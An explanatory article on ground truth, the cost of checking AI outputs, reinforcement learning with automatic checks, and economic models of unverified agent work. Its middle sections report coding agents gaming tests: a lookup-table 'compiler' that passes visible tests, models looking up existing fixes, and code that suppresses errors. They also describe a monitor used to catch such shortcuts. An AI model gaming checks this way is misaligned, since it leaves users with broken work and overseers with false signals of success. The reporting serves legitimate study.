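# Human-verified ground truth when AI can do more than people can check

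## What it means to check an AI output against ground truth

Ground truth is the answer or verdict that people treat as correct when they judge an output. Researchers in remote sensing have used the term since the 1960s for measurements made on the ground rather than inferred from images taken at a distance, as Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff recount in *Position* (2026). In AI, it includes the reference answer to a mathematics question, a radiologist's diagnosis of a scan, and the tests a program has to pass. The subject has become pressing because AI systems now carry out many tasks whose results people cannot reliably check or cannot afford to.

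*Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) reports that many machine-learning researchers would rather drop the term "ground truth", and that those who keep it mean anything from the best available match with the outside world to whatever labels people or programs happened to assign. Högberg and colleagues object that the term hides a series of choices. In one of their examples, a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74% accuracy. When its makers sorted the same pixels into 5 coarser classes, a newly trained model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for, which is why the definition above ends with "for that purpose".

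Human-verified ground truth is ground truth that a competent person has checked, rather than an answer taken from a model or from a source nobody examined. Verification means finding out whether an output is correct and does what people wanted, since an output can be correct without doing what they wanted. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to measure and compare models. Its answer key is the set of reference answers or tests used for scoring. An automatic check is a program that passes or fails an output without human judgement. Examples include unit tests, which run software on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones, and proof checkers, which accept a mathematical proof written in a formal language only if every step follows.

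### Four sources of ground truth

Suppose an AI model proposes a change to the software that schedules a hospital's MRI scanners. Some patients miss their appointments, and an idle scanner is expensive, so the new code estimates each patient's risk of not showing up and books a second patient into the slots most likely to go unused. The hospital wants to know whether the change is good.

One way to check scheduling code written by an AI is to test it on a problem with a known answer. A tester can invent a week of appointments in which, for example, every patient with three missed visits on record will miss this one too, then check whether the code double-books those slots and leaves the others alone. The right answer is certain because the tester built it into the data. Medical researchers do much the same when they insert artificial nodules into real lung scans and count how many a program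 or a radiologist finds. Passing shows that the code can handle a case of this design, but not that real patients behave like the invented ones. The test also includes only the difficulties the tester thought of.

The hospital could also run unit tests to check that a cancelled appointment frees its slot, that nobody is booked on a day when the scanner is closed, and that no slot ever holds three patients. These take seconds, and staff can repeat them after every edit. But the tests need expected results, and it matters where those come from. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it correctly returns "false", since a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. But a test can establish that this answer is correct only if its author took the expected value from the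 rule. If the author ran the existing code and recorded its output, the test will catch later changes but miss any fault that was already there. Mughal and Bilal therefore ask what one could cite to defend each verdict. The same question applies when a language model does the grading (an "AI judge"), because the judge may be relying on a written specification, on criteria a person supplied, or only on what it learned in training.

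Proof checkers are stricter than unit tests but share the same limitation. Lean, a widely used one, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but as Gupta and Joshi point out in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), it does not certify that the statement captures the intended problem.

Researchers have measured how much a set of tests can miss. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what enters a software project, to review code changes that AI agents had written for a well-known programming benchmark. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 of these changes without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency. The agents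 dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Some objections were about style, while others were that the change broke unrelated code or did not fix the fault it was supposed to fix. The agents had one attempt, without the feedback a human contributor would normally get, so the result is stronger evidence that passing the tests doesn't mean the work is finished than it is evidence against the agents' ability.

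A third option is to switch the new scheduler on and watch it for a year. The University Hospital of Zurich has done something close to this, using a predictive model and telephone reminders instead of double-booking. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) trained their model on past MRI appointments, then ran it silently for 13 months and compared its predictions with who actually came. Given one missed and one kept appointment chosen at random, the model ranked the missed one as riskier 65% of the time on old records held back from training and 61% of the time live, where guessing would give 50%. In a nine-month trial that followed, a staff member telephoned 274 high-risk patients but did not call a comparison group of 460. In the calling group, 21.9% of patients missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% in the comparison group.

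The predictions were better than chance but the calls changed nothing overall, which no unit test could have revealed. Yet an observed outcome is easy to misread. Patients who answered the telephone missed 18.4% of their appointments, and patients who did not answer missed 26.7%. A hospital without a comparison group might well have concluded that the calls worked, when people who answer the telephone may simply be people who keep appointments. A year of observation shows what happened in that hospital in that year, but it does not establish the cause without a comparison group, and the next year may be different. In Zurich, prostate scans grew from 2 or 3% of appointments in the training period to nearly 10% by the end of the trial.

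Finally, the hospital can ask an experienced scheduler and a software engineer to judge the proposed change. They can consider things that nobody wrote down. Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* describes an example. A clinic measures its performance by a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's overtime and idle time, and it overbooks the patients most likely to miss their appointments. If those patients mostly belong to one demographic group, that group ends up in the overbooked slots and waits longer. The clinic's measured performance still improves, and the change would pass all the unit tests described above. Finding the problem takes a person who thinks to check which patients are waiting.

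Such a verdict means that a competent person found the change acceptable that day. In the METR study, maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that human programmers had written and the projects had already accepted; they accepted about 68% of them. Högberg and colleagues note that radiologists disagree with one another about the same scan, and sometimes with their own earlier reading of it. The other three sources also depend on human judgment, because people plant the patterns, write the tests and decide what counts as a missed appointment. Expert judgment is therefore better seen as a variable part of all four sources than as a firm foundation for the other three.

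### Why a check may be missing

The Zurich team had 300,862 status updates covering 48,024 appointments but no ready-made record of which patients had attended. They wrote a program to work this out. Labelling everything by hand was not feasible, so they looked up 329 appointments in the hospital's own system, using 164 to correct the program and keeping 165 to test it. The first version agreed with the hand-collected records only 59.0% of the time. After repeated corrections, agreement rose to 99.7%. Even a fact as simple as whether a patient missed an appointment therefore depended on human-verified ground truth, but a few hundred look-ups were enough to support a dataset more than a hundred times larger.

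Automation is the other usual way to reduce cost. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls automated benchmarks particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but adds that they cannot meet every objective. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, warns that once evaluators decide to automate the grading, they tend to measure whatever a machine can score. It recommends comparing the automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, as in the Zurich method.

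Sometimes the ground truth becomes available too late. The time between producing an output and learning whether it was right is called feedback latency, and spending more money does little to shorten it. If the hospital needs a year of attendance records to judge a scheduler, and the AI proposes a new version every week, the AI will have proposed about fifty more versions before the hospital can judge the first.

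The remaining possibility is that nobody is competent to judge the output. Högberg and colleagues mention in passing that developers use human answers to train and evaluate a system they hope will surpass the people who gave those answers. If the new scheduler relies on an optimisation method that no engineer can follow, hiring more reviewers only adds opinions from people who cannot tell whether it is right. There may still be another way to check, since a proof checker can verify a proof that no reader understands, and people can count empty scanner slots without understanding the code. Where no such substitute exists, spending more or waiting longer will not provide a check.

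Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, raises a related case. Much real work is open-ended, its goals shift along the way, and people may not agree afterwards on whether somebody did it well. Even skilled reviewers have no ground truth to check such work against until they agree on a standard.

### Wrong outputs and unknown ones

An unchecked output is not necessarily wrong, which matters when calculating a success rate. Suppose the AI proposes 100 changes to the scheduler and the hospital's engineers have time to examine 60, of which 50 work and 10 do not. The success rate for all 100 is between 50%, if every unexamined change is faulty, and 90%, if every one works. The rate among the examined changes is 83%, but it applies to the rest only if they are similar, which is doubtful if the engineers put off the complicated ones.

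Datasets can lose the distinction between known and unknown answers. Högberg and colleagues describe a collection of mushroom records, much used in machine learning, that divides mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its source also had a category for mushrooms of unknown edibility, which the compiler labeled poisonous. This is sensible caution for people picking mushrooms but poor record-keeping, because nobody using the dataset can tell which mushrooms are known to be poisonous and which are unexamined.

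An output that fails a check is also not necessarily wrong. A checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one widely used programming benchmark are broken. One of the faults it lists is tests that require details missing from the instructions, so that working code fails. The METR study counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would refuse. To check this assumption, its researchers had maintainers look at 31 failed changes covering 27 issues, and found valid work rejected on only one issue, though the sample was small.

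### One ground truth for measuring and for training

Developers very often train a model with the same reference answers and tests they use to measure it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers, describe the basic unit suppliers sell as a prompt with a grader attached. The prompt might be, for instance, an instruction to build a summary table from a spreadsheet, with a reference solution for the grader to compare the result against. Developers can use the prompt and grader as a benchmark item or as training material. An employee of one supplier said demand for training was 10 to 20 times the demand for benchmarking.

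Gupta and Joshi write the score as *r* = *V*(*x*, *y*, *y*\*), where *x* is the prompt, *y* the model's response, *y*\* the answer key or set of tests, and *V* the checker, which returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The score can be wrong either because the key *y*\* is wrong or because *V* compares the response incorrectly with a correct key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction and gives examples of faulty keys: incorrect labels in the image collection ImageNet, incorrect reference answers in the database-query collection BIRD, and tests that cover too little in the programming benchmark SWE-Bench.

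A wrong *r* in a benchmark distorts a score, which someone may later correct, but a wrong *r* in training changes the model. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey of 58 studies that the pattern of the mistakes matters more than their number. Random mistakes mostly slow learning. Mistaken passes that the model can learn to cause are worse, because training then reinforces whatever produced them, and real performance can stall or collapse while the score keeps rising. If the hospital's tests ignore waiting times, training against them will not discourage long waits, and a benchmark built from the same tests will not reveal them.

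Human checking can't grow as fast as the work that needs it. The amount of work AI can do scales with computing power, so a developer with twice the hardware can have roughly twice as many scheduling changes written in the same time. Checking scales with people's time, and the scheduler who knows how the scanner rooms run has no more hours than before. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic model on this difference. It uses the term "measurability gap" for the distance between what AI agents can do cheaply and what people can afford to verify. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray describes how this happens in a software company. The AI writes thousands of lines of code in minutes, people try to review them line by line, and the code often ships anyway.

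## What makes a task cheap or expensive to check

Reading code line by line is slow, but many answers take only a moment to check. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. Sudoku has the same asymmetry, since a solver may have to try many candidates, while a checker only has to look at each row, column and box.

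Some tasks are about as hard to check as to do, and others are harder to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less means doing the addition again. An essay full of factual claims can take longer to check than to write, because the writer can make up a statistic in seconds and the checker has to search for it. Wei's most extreme example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but researchers would need years to test.

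Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, although engineers need years to write one. This seems overstated, because a quick check covers only what shows on the screen. A visitor can see that a photo uploads, but not whether a stranger could open someone else's private photos.

The effort a check takes also depends on what somebody prepared beforehand. With an answer key, checking the 900-digit sum only requires comparing two strings of digits. With a good set of tests, a programmer can check a solution to a coding exercise without reading it. Somebody still has to work out the key or write the tests correctly, but they only have to do it once for thousands of later checks.

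### Wei's five conditions

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the verdict correlates closely with the quality of the solution, and a grader can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. The table applies these properties to a program that sorts lists, a candidate drug and a corporate strategy.

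| Condition | Sorting program | Drug candidate | Corporate strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on what is good | Yes: the same items, in order | Mostly, though people weigh side effects differently | No: owners, staff and customers want different things |
| Check takes seconds | Yes | No: trials take years | No: results take years |
| Many checks at once | Yes: thousands of lists | Hardly: every trial needs its own patients | No: a company follows one strategy at a time |
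| Verdict tracks quality | Closely, if the lists are varied | Only with a large comparison group | Poorly: competitors and the economy also move profits |
| Solutions can be ranked | Yes, by share of lists sorted or by speed | Yes, by size of effect | Only by guessing how the rejected strategies would have done |

Even the sorting program takes some care to check. A test that checks only whether the output is in order will pass a program that returns an empty list, so the tester also has to confirm that every item is still there. The program could sort any number of lists correctly and still fail on another, but one badly sorted list is enough to prove that it doesn't always work. That list is a witness, a small piece of evidence that proves an error and that anyone can check on its own.

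A laboratory can measure fairly quickly how tightly the drug binds to a protein involved in the disease, and a program can estimate this even faster. Developers can optimise for binding, but a compound that binds well can still be useless or harmful in patients. The corporate strategy has no comparable quick test. Its results take years to arrive, and they show only how the chosen strategy performed.

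Wei derives a "verifier's law" from the five conditions: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei calls the relation "proportional", which is imprecise because verifiability has no unit. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei also notes that benchmarks that don't meet the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The way developers train models is a better argument for the law.

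### Training a model on checks

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check grades the model's output. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form in which this check covers only the final answer.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem. The attempts differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. A program compares the 16 final answers with the answer key, and 4 pass. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each passing attempt scored 0.75 above average and each failing attempt 0.25 below. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the words of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. The adjusted model then tries a new batch of problems.

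Training doesn't require worked solutions, but the problems must be the right difficulty for the model. If all 16 attempts at a problem pass, or all 16 fail, every attempt scores exactly the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The method needs a large number of verdicts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its models of that name, describes training steps of 1,568 problems with 16 attempts each, or about 25,000 attempts per step. Thirty such steps need about 750,000 verdicts. A person who took ten minutes over each would need 125,000 hours, or about sixty years of full-time work. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this phase of training for its larger model, and grading accounted for 12.7% of the computing cost. The model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

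So developers train most on tasks that are easy to check. Coding made up 68% of Xiaomi's training tasks. For cybersecurity, Xiaomi trained the model to reproduce known software bugs, partly because OSS-Fuzz could supply tens of thousands of bugs that people had confirmed by hand, far more than other security tasks offer. Xiaomi also built its own checker, which accepts an attempt only if the program crashes in the way and at the place given in the original bug report. The company rejected AI judges because they gave different verdicts on the same attempt.

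A developer can also use easy checks without training a general skill. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check. To find the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 smaller ones, it proposes arrangements, measures them and builds on the best. It doesn't matter whether the method works on other problems, because people wanted the answer to this one.

Research and long coding projects are harder to train on because the result can be judged only after a long series of actions, if at all. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) concludes that the difficulty of checking what agents did often limits their training more than their raw capability does.

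### When the check leaves something out

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a program that passes a set of tests can still fall short of doing the job. It used 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The coding agents received a written specification and a set of tests that tried each feature separately. The researchers kept back a second set that combined the same features. For example, the visible tests for a database joined two tables in one query and grouped rows in another, while a hidden test might do both at once. The specification already required everything in the hidden tests.

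The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Anthropic's agent Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. In the most blatant case, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" (a program that translates source code into something a computer can run) that was really a lookup table of the test inputs. It could pass the tests, but it had no output for any program that wasn't in the table.

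Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two scores "reward hacking", which is too broad. The term usually means scoring well on a measure without doing the intended task, but many of the agents' failures came from building features separately that then didn't share data properly, a mistake human programmers also make without meaning to cheat. The result is still much the same for the person who ordered the database, because the tests pass and the software doesn't work. The difference also grew with the length of the code, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase among the runs with the largest differences.

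These agents were fitting their code to the tests while they worked. Training can turn such a shortcut into a habit. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, reports that a model looked up an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts at its training tasks, but that those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. Training that rewards passing will therefore tend to reinforce looking up the answer.

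The Qwen Team compared a model trained on tests alone with one trained with a monitor that checked the log of each attempt and lowered the reward for suspicious steps. The results below are averages over three versions of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench.

| | Tests alone | Tests and monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
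| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Anyone who looked only at the totals would have picked the wrong model. The comparison has a weakness because the same monitor shaped the training and counted the shortcuts, so any trick it missed would count as a legitimate pass. To reduce this risk, the Qwen Team had an AI reviewer search for new tricks after each stage of training and added those it found to the monitor's list.

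Xiaomi found similar behaviour. When its model was asked to fix a fault in pytest, a software testing tool, it installed a newer version and read the published fix. Xiaomi then cut off network access, deleted leftover files that might contain answers, and ran a separate agent to find further leaks. Each round of cleaning exposed more leaks, and Xiaomi continued until the agent found none. In the final training runs, confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts.

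Other problems were less like cheating. Under pressure to pass more tests, Xiaomi's models began to write code that suppressed error messages and accepted invalid input. Such code is less likely to fail a test, but its real faults are harder to notice. Xiaomi reduced this behaviour by adding an AI grader that compared passing attempts and favoured the cleaner ones.

It is still unclear how readily models learn these shortcuts. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that its models learned to exploit weak tests very slowly, if at all, unless researchers prompted them to look for exploits. Some of the incorrect solutions that passed were genuine attempts with bugs that the tests missed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) compares several studies and finds that they disagree on whether more capable models do better or worse. SpecBench, for example, found a smaller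 gap between visible and hidden scores in stronger models, although even the strongest still had a gap.

The Qwen Team argues that for coding agents, producing a plausible solution is now easier than reliably checking it, whereas it used to be harder. The SpecBench results fit this claim, but only for checks of the whole job. Running a test is as easy as ever, but finding out whether the tests cover everything the user wanted is hard. It is harder still when the model has practised on those tests, because its remaining mistakes are the ones they don't catch.

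### Whether the training carries over to other tasks

Most work has no automatic check, so it matters whether training a model on checkable problems also improves it at other tasks. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields.

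The training method seemed to explain much of this. The researchers trained two versions of one base model on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement for correct final answers and the other by imitation of a stronger model's worked solutions. On a coding benchmark, the base model scored 29.7, the reinforcement version 40.6 and the imitation version 21.9. On a test of following instructions, the base model scored 69.2, the reinforcement version 70.0 and the imitation version 42.3.

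Later results are more mixed. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9 to 24 but made its coding worse. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that logic and puzzle scores barely changed when the model trained on other fields, while mathematics scores rose by about 20 points whichever of four fields it trained on. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two different base models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and on many other tasks one model improved while the other declined.

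Cheng and colleagues suggest that training mainly changes which strategies a model tends to choose. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from one of the base models, before and after training, and had a language model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. The trained model will do worse on another task if that task needs a strategy that has become rarer. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question, so training did more than narrow the choice. The base model may have been able to use some of those strategies, but too rarely for them to show up in 16 tries.

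None of this concerns open-ended work, which Yin and colleagues tested more directly by training copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics with an answer key. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model (a separate model trained on human preferences) scored its responses.

| | Base model | Mathematics with answer key | Chat with reward model |
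| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics helped with open-ended requests, but only about half as much as training on those requests. More surprisingly, the copy trained on chat without an answer key gained almost as much in mathematics as the copy that had one. Together with the finding that training in any of four fields raised mathematics scores, this suggests that short training of a small model largely brings out abilities it already had. On the hardest competition problems, the copy with the answer key did better, getting 14.3% correct compared with 11.7%. The verifier's law may therefore apply better to long training at the limit of a model's ability than to experiments of this size, which cannot test it under those conditions.

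The open-ended scores also came from an AI judge, which compared the model's responses with those of another model. Any study of whether training carries over to tasks without a check needs some way to check those tasks, so there is no evidence for tasks that neither people nor AI judges can grade. None of these studies covers corporate strategy. Developers can make some open-ended work checkable by writing rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer, as Xiaomi did for office tasks.

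### Mathematics as the strongest case

Mathematics meets Wei's conditions better than almost any other subject. In July 2026 it produced an unusually clear example of an answer that was hard to find and easy to check. The example concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These take several numbers and return several numbers, using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different outputs. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two points share an output, however far apart they are.

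Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample on social media. As Monash Lens reported in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Alpöge had found it using the company's model Fable 5. The map takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns these three:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

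A reader can check by hand that the map sends three points to the same output and therefore has no inverse. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the quantity 1 + xy equals −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are 0. The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives (−1/4, 0, 0). The remaining step is to calculate the Jacobian determinant, which is −2 everywhere.

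In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao says the map is extremely quick to verify and explains why brute force would have been unlikely to find it. Each of its three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, but the determinant could have had more than a thousand terms besides the constant, and all of them have to cancel. Once the map is written down, a sceptic can check it without trusting Fable or Anthropic.

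The check is short because the conjecture was about all maps of a certain kind, so one exception refutes it. If the conjecture had been true, a proof would have had to cover every such map, and someone would have had to check the whole argument. When an AI model writes a long proof of that kind, a proof checker such as Lean can check it instead of a person.

The proof checker tests every step, so it is stricter than comparing final answers with a key, which will pass a correct number reached by faulty reasoning. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the proof, how long it is, or how many failed attempts came before it. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement unless the checker has a fault or the file contains an unproved assumption.

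People still have to confirm that the formal statement, and the definitions it rests on, mean what they intended. This is much less work than reading a long proof, but it requires knowing both the mathematics and the formal language. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. A mistaken definition can do more damage. If no object satisfies it, any theorem about all such objects is vacuously true and easy to prove.

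Even the Jacobian counterexample went through this process. Lean versions appeared on the day it was announced, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it in another proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They also proved that each entry of the formal Jacobian correctly describes how one output changes with one input. If they had just typed the entries in, a slip could have led Isabelle to certify a determinant of −2 for a matrix that wasn't the map's Jacobian.

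A verified result can also remain unexplained. Tao wrote up an explanation the day after the announcement, building on other mathematicians' geometric account, to make the map seem less miraculous. Such an explanation may show mathematicians where else the idea could work, and the conjecture is still open in two dimensions. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic has three different linear factors, any of them could have been the linear polynomial, with the other two making up the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output. The counterexample is this multiplication, restricted to a carefully chosen three-dimensional set of inputs. It works only because that set is ordinary three-dimensional space in other coordinates. Tao could confirm this by calculation, but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

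## A cost model of the gap between doing and checking

Alpöge's map was hard to find but easy to check. AI is reversing this in a lot of paid work. An agent can draft a contract or a five-year investment plan for a few dollars of computing, while the lawyer or analyst who could judge the draft costs as much as before. Catalini and colleagues, three business-school researchers, model this difference by giving every task two costs, one for having an agent do it and one for having a person verify the result.

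The model is useful for classifying tasks but less convincing as a forecast, because its assumptions already contain much of what it predicts.

### The two costs

The cost to automate a task is:

task entropy ÷ (compute × knowledge)

Entropy is the number of things someone would have to measure to get the task right. It is low for copying invoice totals into a ledger and high for business strategy. Compute is the stock of computing power. Knowledge is the sum of public information, such as published research, and firms' private information, such as records of unusual cases. If compute doubles and knowledge grows by half, every task costs a third as much to automate. An agent takes over a task once this cost falls below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it.

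The cost to verify is:

wage × feedback latency ÷ experience

The wage here is that of the expert who does the checking. Feedback latency ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost of checking because experienced experts can often foresee how something will turn out, but they also earn higher wages. Checking is affordable when it costs less than the verification budget, which is the most the agent's deployer would pay for it.

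Compute appears only in the first formula, so building more data centres makes more tasks worth automating but does not change the cost of checking. Wages appear in both formulas, so a general rise in wages makes more tasks worth handing to agents and fewer tasks affordable to check.

Catalini and colleagues prove from this that as compute grows without limit, agents take over every task, while human experience still limits how much people can verify. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the formulas. It would fail if computing power made checking cheaper too. They consider that case, with AI systems as the checkers, and reject it, arguing that such checkers share the agents' blind spots. They accept that better monitoring tools can shorten feedback latency.

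How much such tools could help depends on why a task is hard to check. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how organisations will buy and combine AI services, argues that if a task is hard to check only because nobody has invested in tools for checking it, the difficulty should matter less as the tools improve. This applies to a company that has never kept proper logs of its agents' actions, but not to a researcher who has to wait five years to find out how many patients survive that long.

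### Ten tasks in four regimes

Four quantities follow from the two costs. Agent measurability is the share of tasks that agents can do for less than the human wage. Human measurability is the share that people can afford to verify. The verifiable share is the share of all tasks that meet both conditions. The measurability gap is agent measurability minus human measurability.

Suppose an economy consists of ten equally important tasks. Agents can do seven of them cheaply, checking is affordable for six, and four meet both conditions. The table shows how many tasks fall in each of the model's four regimes.

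| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap to automate | 4 (Safe Industrial Zone) | 3 (Runaway Risk Zone) |
| Expensive to automate | 2 (Human Artisan Zone) | 1 (Pure Tacit Zone) |

Converting a hospital's appointment records to a new format might belong in the safe zone, while the five-year investment plan might belong in the runaway zone. Mending a leaking pipe is artisan work, because a robot plumber would be expensive but anyone can see whether the leak has stopped. Reconciling two departments that have quarrelled for years may be purely tacit, because it is hard to automate and hard to judge until much later.

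Three of the ten tasks are cheap for agents to do but too expensive for anyone to check, so the exposure is 0.3. The gap is smaller, 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, because it subtracts the two artisan tasks from these three runaway ones. This understates the risk, since being able to check a plumber's work does not help anyone check an investment plan. In general, the exposure equals the gap plus the artisan share, which here is 0.1 + 0.2.

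Catalini and colleagues note that the gap can be negative, and that the risk comes from agent measurability minus the verifiable share. They still use the gap as their measure because they expect agents to become cheap on nearly everything, which would empty the artisan zone and make the gap equal the exposure. If agents were cheap on all ten tasks and checking were still affordable on six, both the gap and the exposure would be 0.4.

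Until then, the choice of how to measure the gap matters, because the rest of the model uses it. In one equation, agents' behaviour drifts from what people intended in proportion to the gap, and does not drift if the gap is zero or negative. If somebody finds an affordable way to check the one tacit task, human measurability rises to 0.7, the gap closes, and the drift stops in the model, although agents are still doing the same three tasks unchecked. A government that adopted the gap as its target could meet it by making the wrong tasks easier to check.

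### What the leak formula counts

Catalini and colleagues call the damage from unverified work a "Trojan Horse" externality. They have in mind output that scores well on every available measure and uses up real resources but does not do what people wanted. An investment fund run by an agent might report steady returns for years while building up a risk that eventually ruins it. The size of this leak is:

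(1 − alignment) × (1 − verifiable share) × agent labour

Alignment runs from 0 to 1 and describes how closely the agents follow human intent. The middle term, one minus the verifiable share, is a problem because it includes tasks that nobody has automated. In the ten-task economy the verifiable share is 0.4, so this term is 0.6, or six tasks. Three of these are the runaway tasks. The other three are the artisan and tacit tasks, which have no agent that could cause a leak.

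Later, the paper interprets the verifiable share in this formula as a share of the tasks agents actually do. The verifiable share is then 4/7 and the unverified share 3/7, or about 0.43. With 100 units of agent labour and an alignment of 0.9, the leak is 6 units on the original definition and 4.3 on the corrected one. The correction works, but it leaves one symbol with two meanings, which agree only once agents are cheap for every task.

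Even after the correction, the model gives no value to unverified work that follows human intent. About 57 of the 100 units are verified and enter the production formula as useful work. Of the 43 unverified units, 4.3 count as leak. The other 39 or so follow human intent but appear in neither the production formula nor the leak formula. A buyer who cannot tell good work from bad will pay less for it, but few buyers would pay nothing if nine-tenths of it is good. Assigning zero value to these units is part of the reason Catalini and colleagues conclude that society's capacity to verify strictly caps the value of AI output.

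The model also errs in the other direction. It includes a task in the verifiable share if somebody could afford to check it, whether or not anybody does, and then treats all the work on that task as good. The METR study found that even code that has passed its tests may not be good enough to use.

### Automatic checks as execution

Catalini and colleagues divide human work into measurable and non-measurable kinds, and they count verification as non-measurable only while it resists measurement. Once a check becomes something like a unit test, they reclassify it as execution. Human verification is then scarce partly by definition, because a check that stops being scarce no longer counts as verification. The cost curves still treat automatic checks as verification, and the paper's own example of something quick to verify is a compiler error that appears in milliseconds. The circular definition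 is therefore more of a problem for the claim that human oversight is the lasting bottleneck than for the sorting of tasks.

Gan's *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a study of how AI affects different kinds of work, keeps automatic checks inside verification. In its formula, the share of outputs that get checked is:

automatic share + (1 − automatic share) × (human capacity ÷ human checking needed)

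The result cannot exceed 1. In Gan's example, the automatic share is 0.2 and there are enough people to do half of the remaining checking, so the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If AI doubles the number of outputs and the staff stays the same, the share checked falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. With an automatic share of 0.8, the same doubling lowers the share checked only from 0.9 to 0.85. Human coverage halves in both cases, so somebody who counted only human checks might be equally alarmed by both.

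Gan's formula takes the automatic checks at face value. SpecBench's lookup table, which stood in for a compiler, would count as checked.

### Latency, effort and liability

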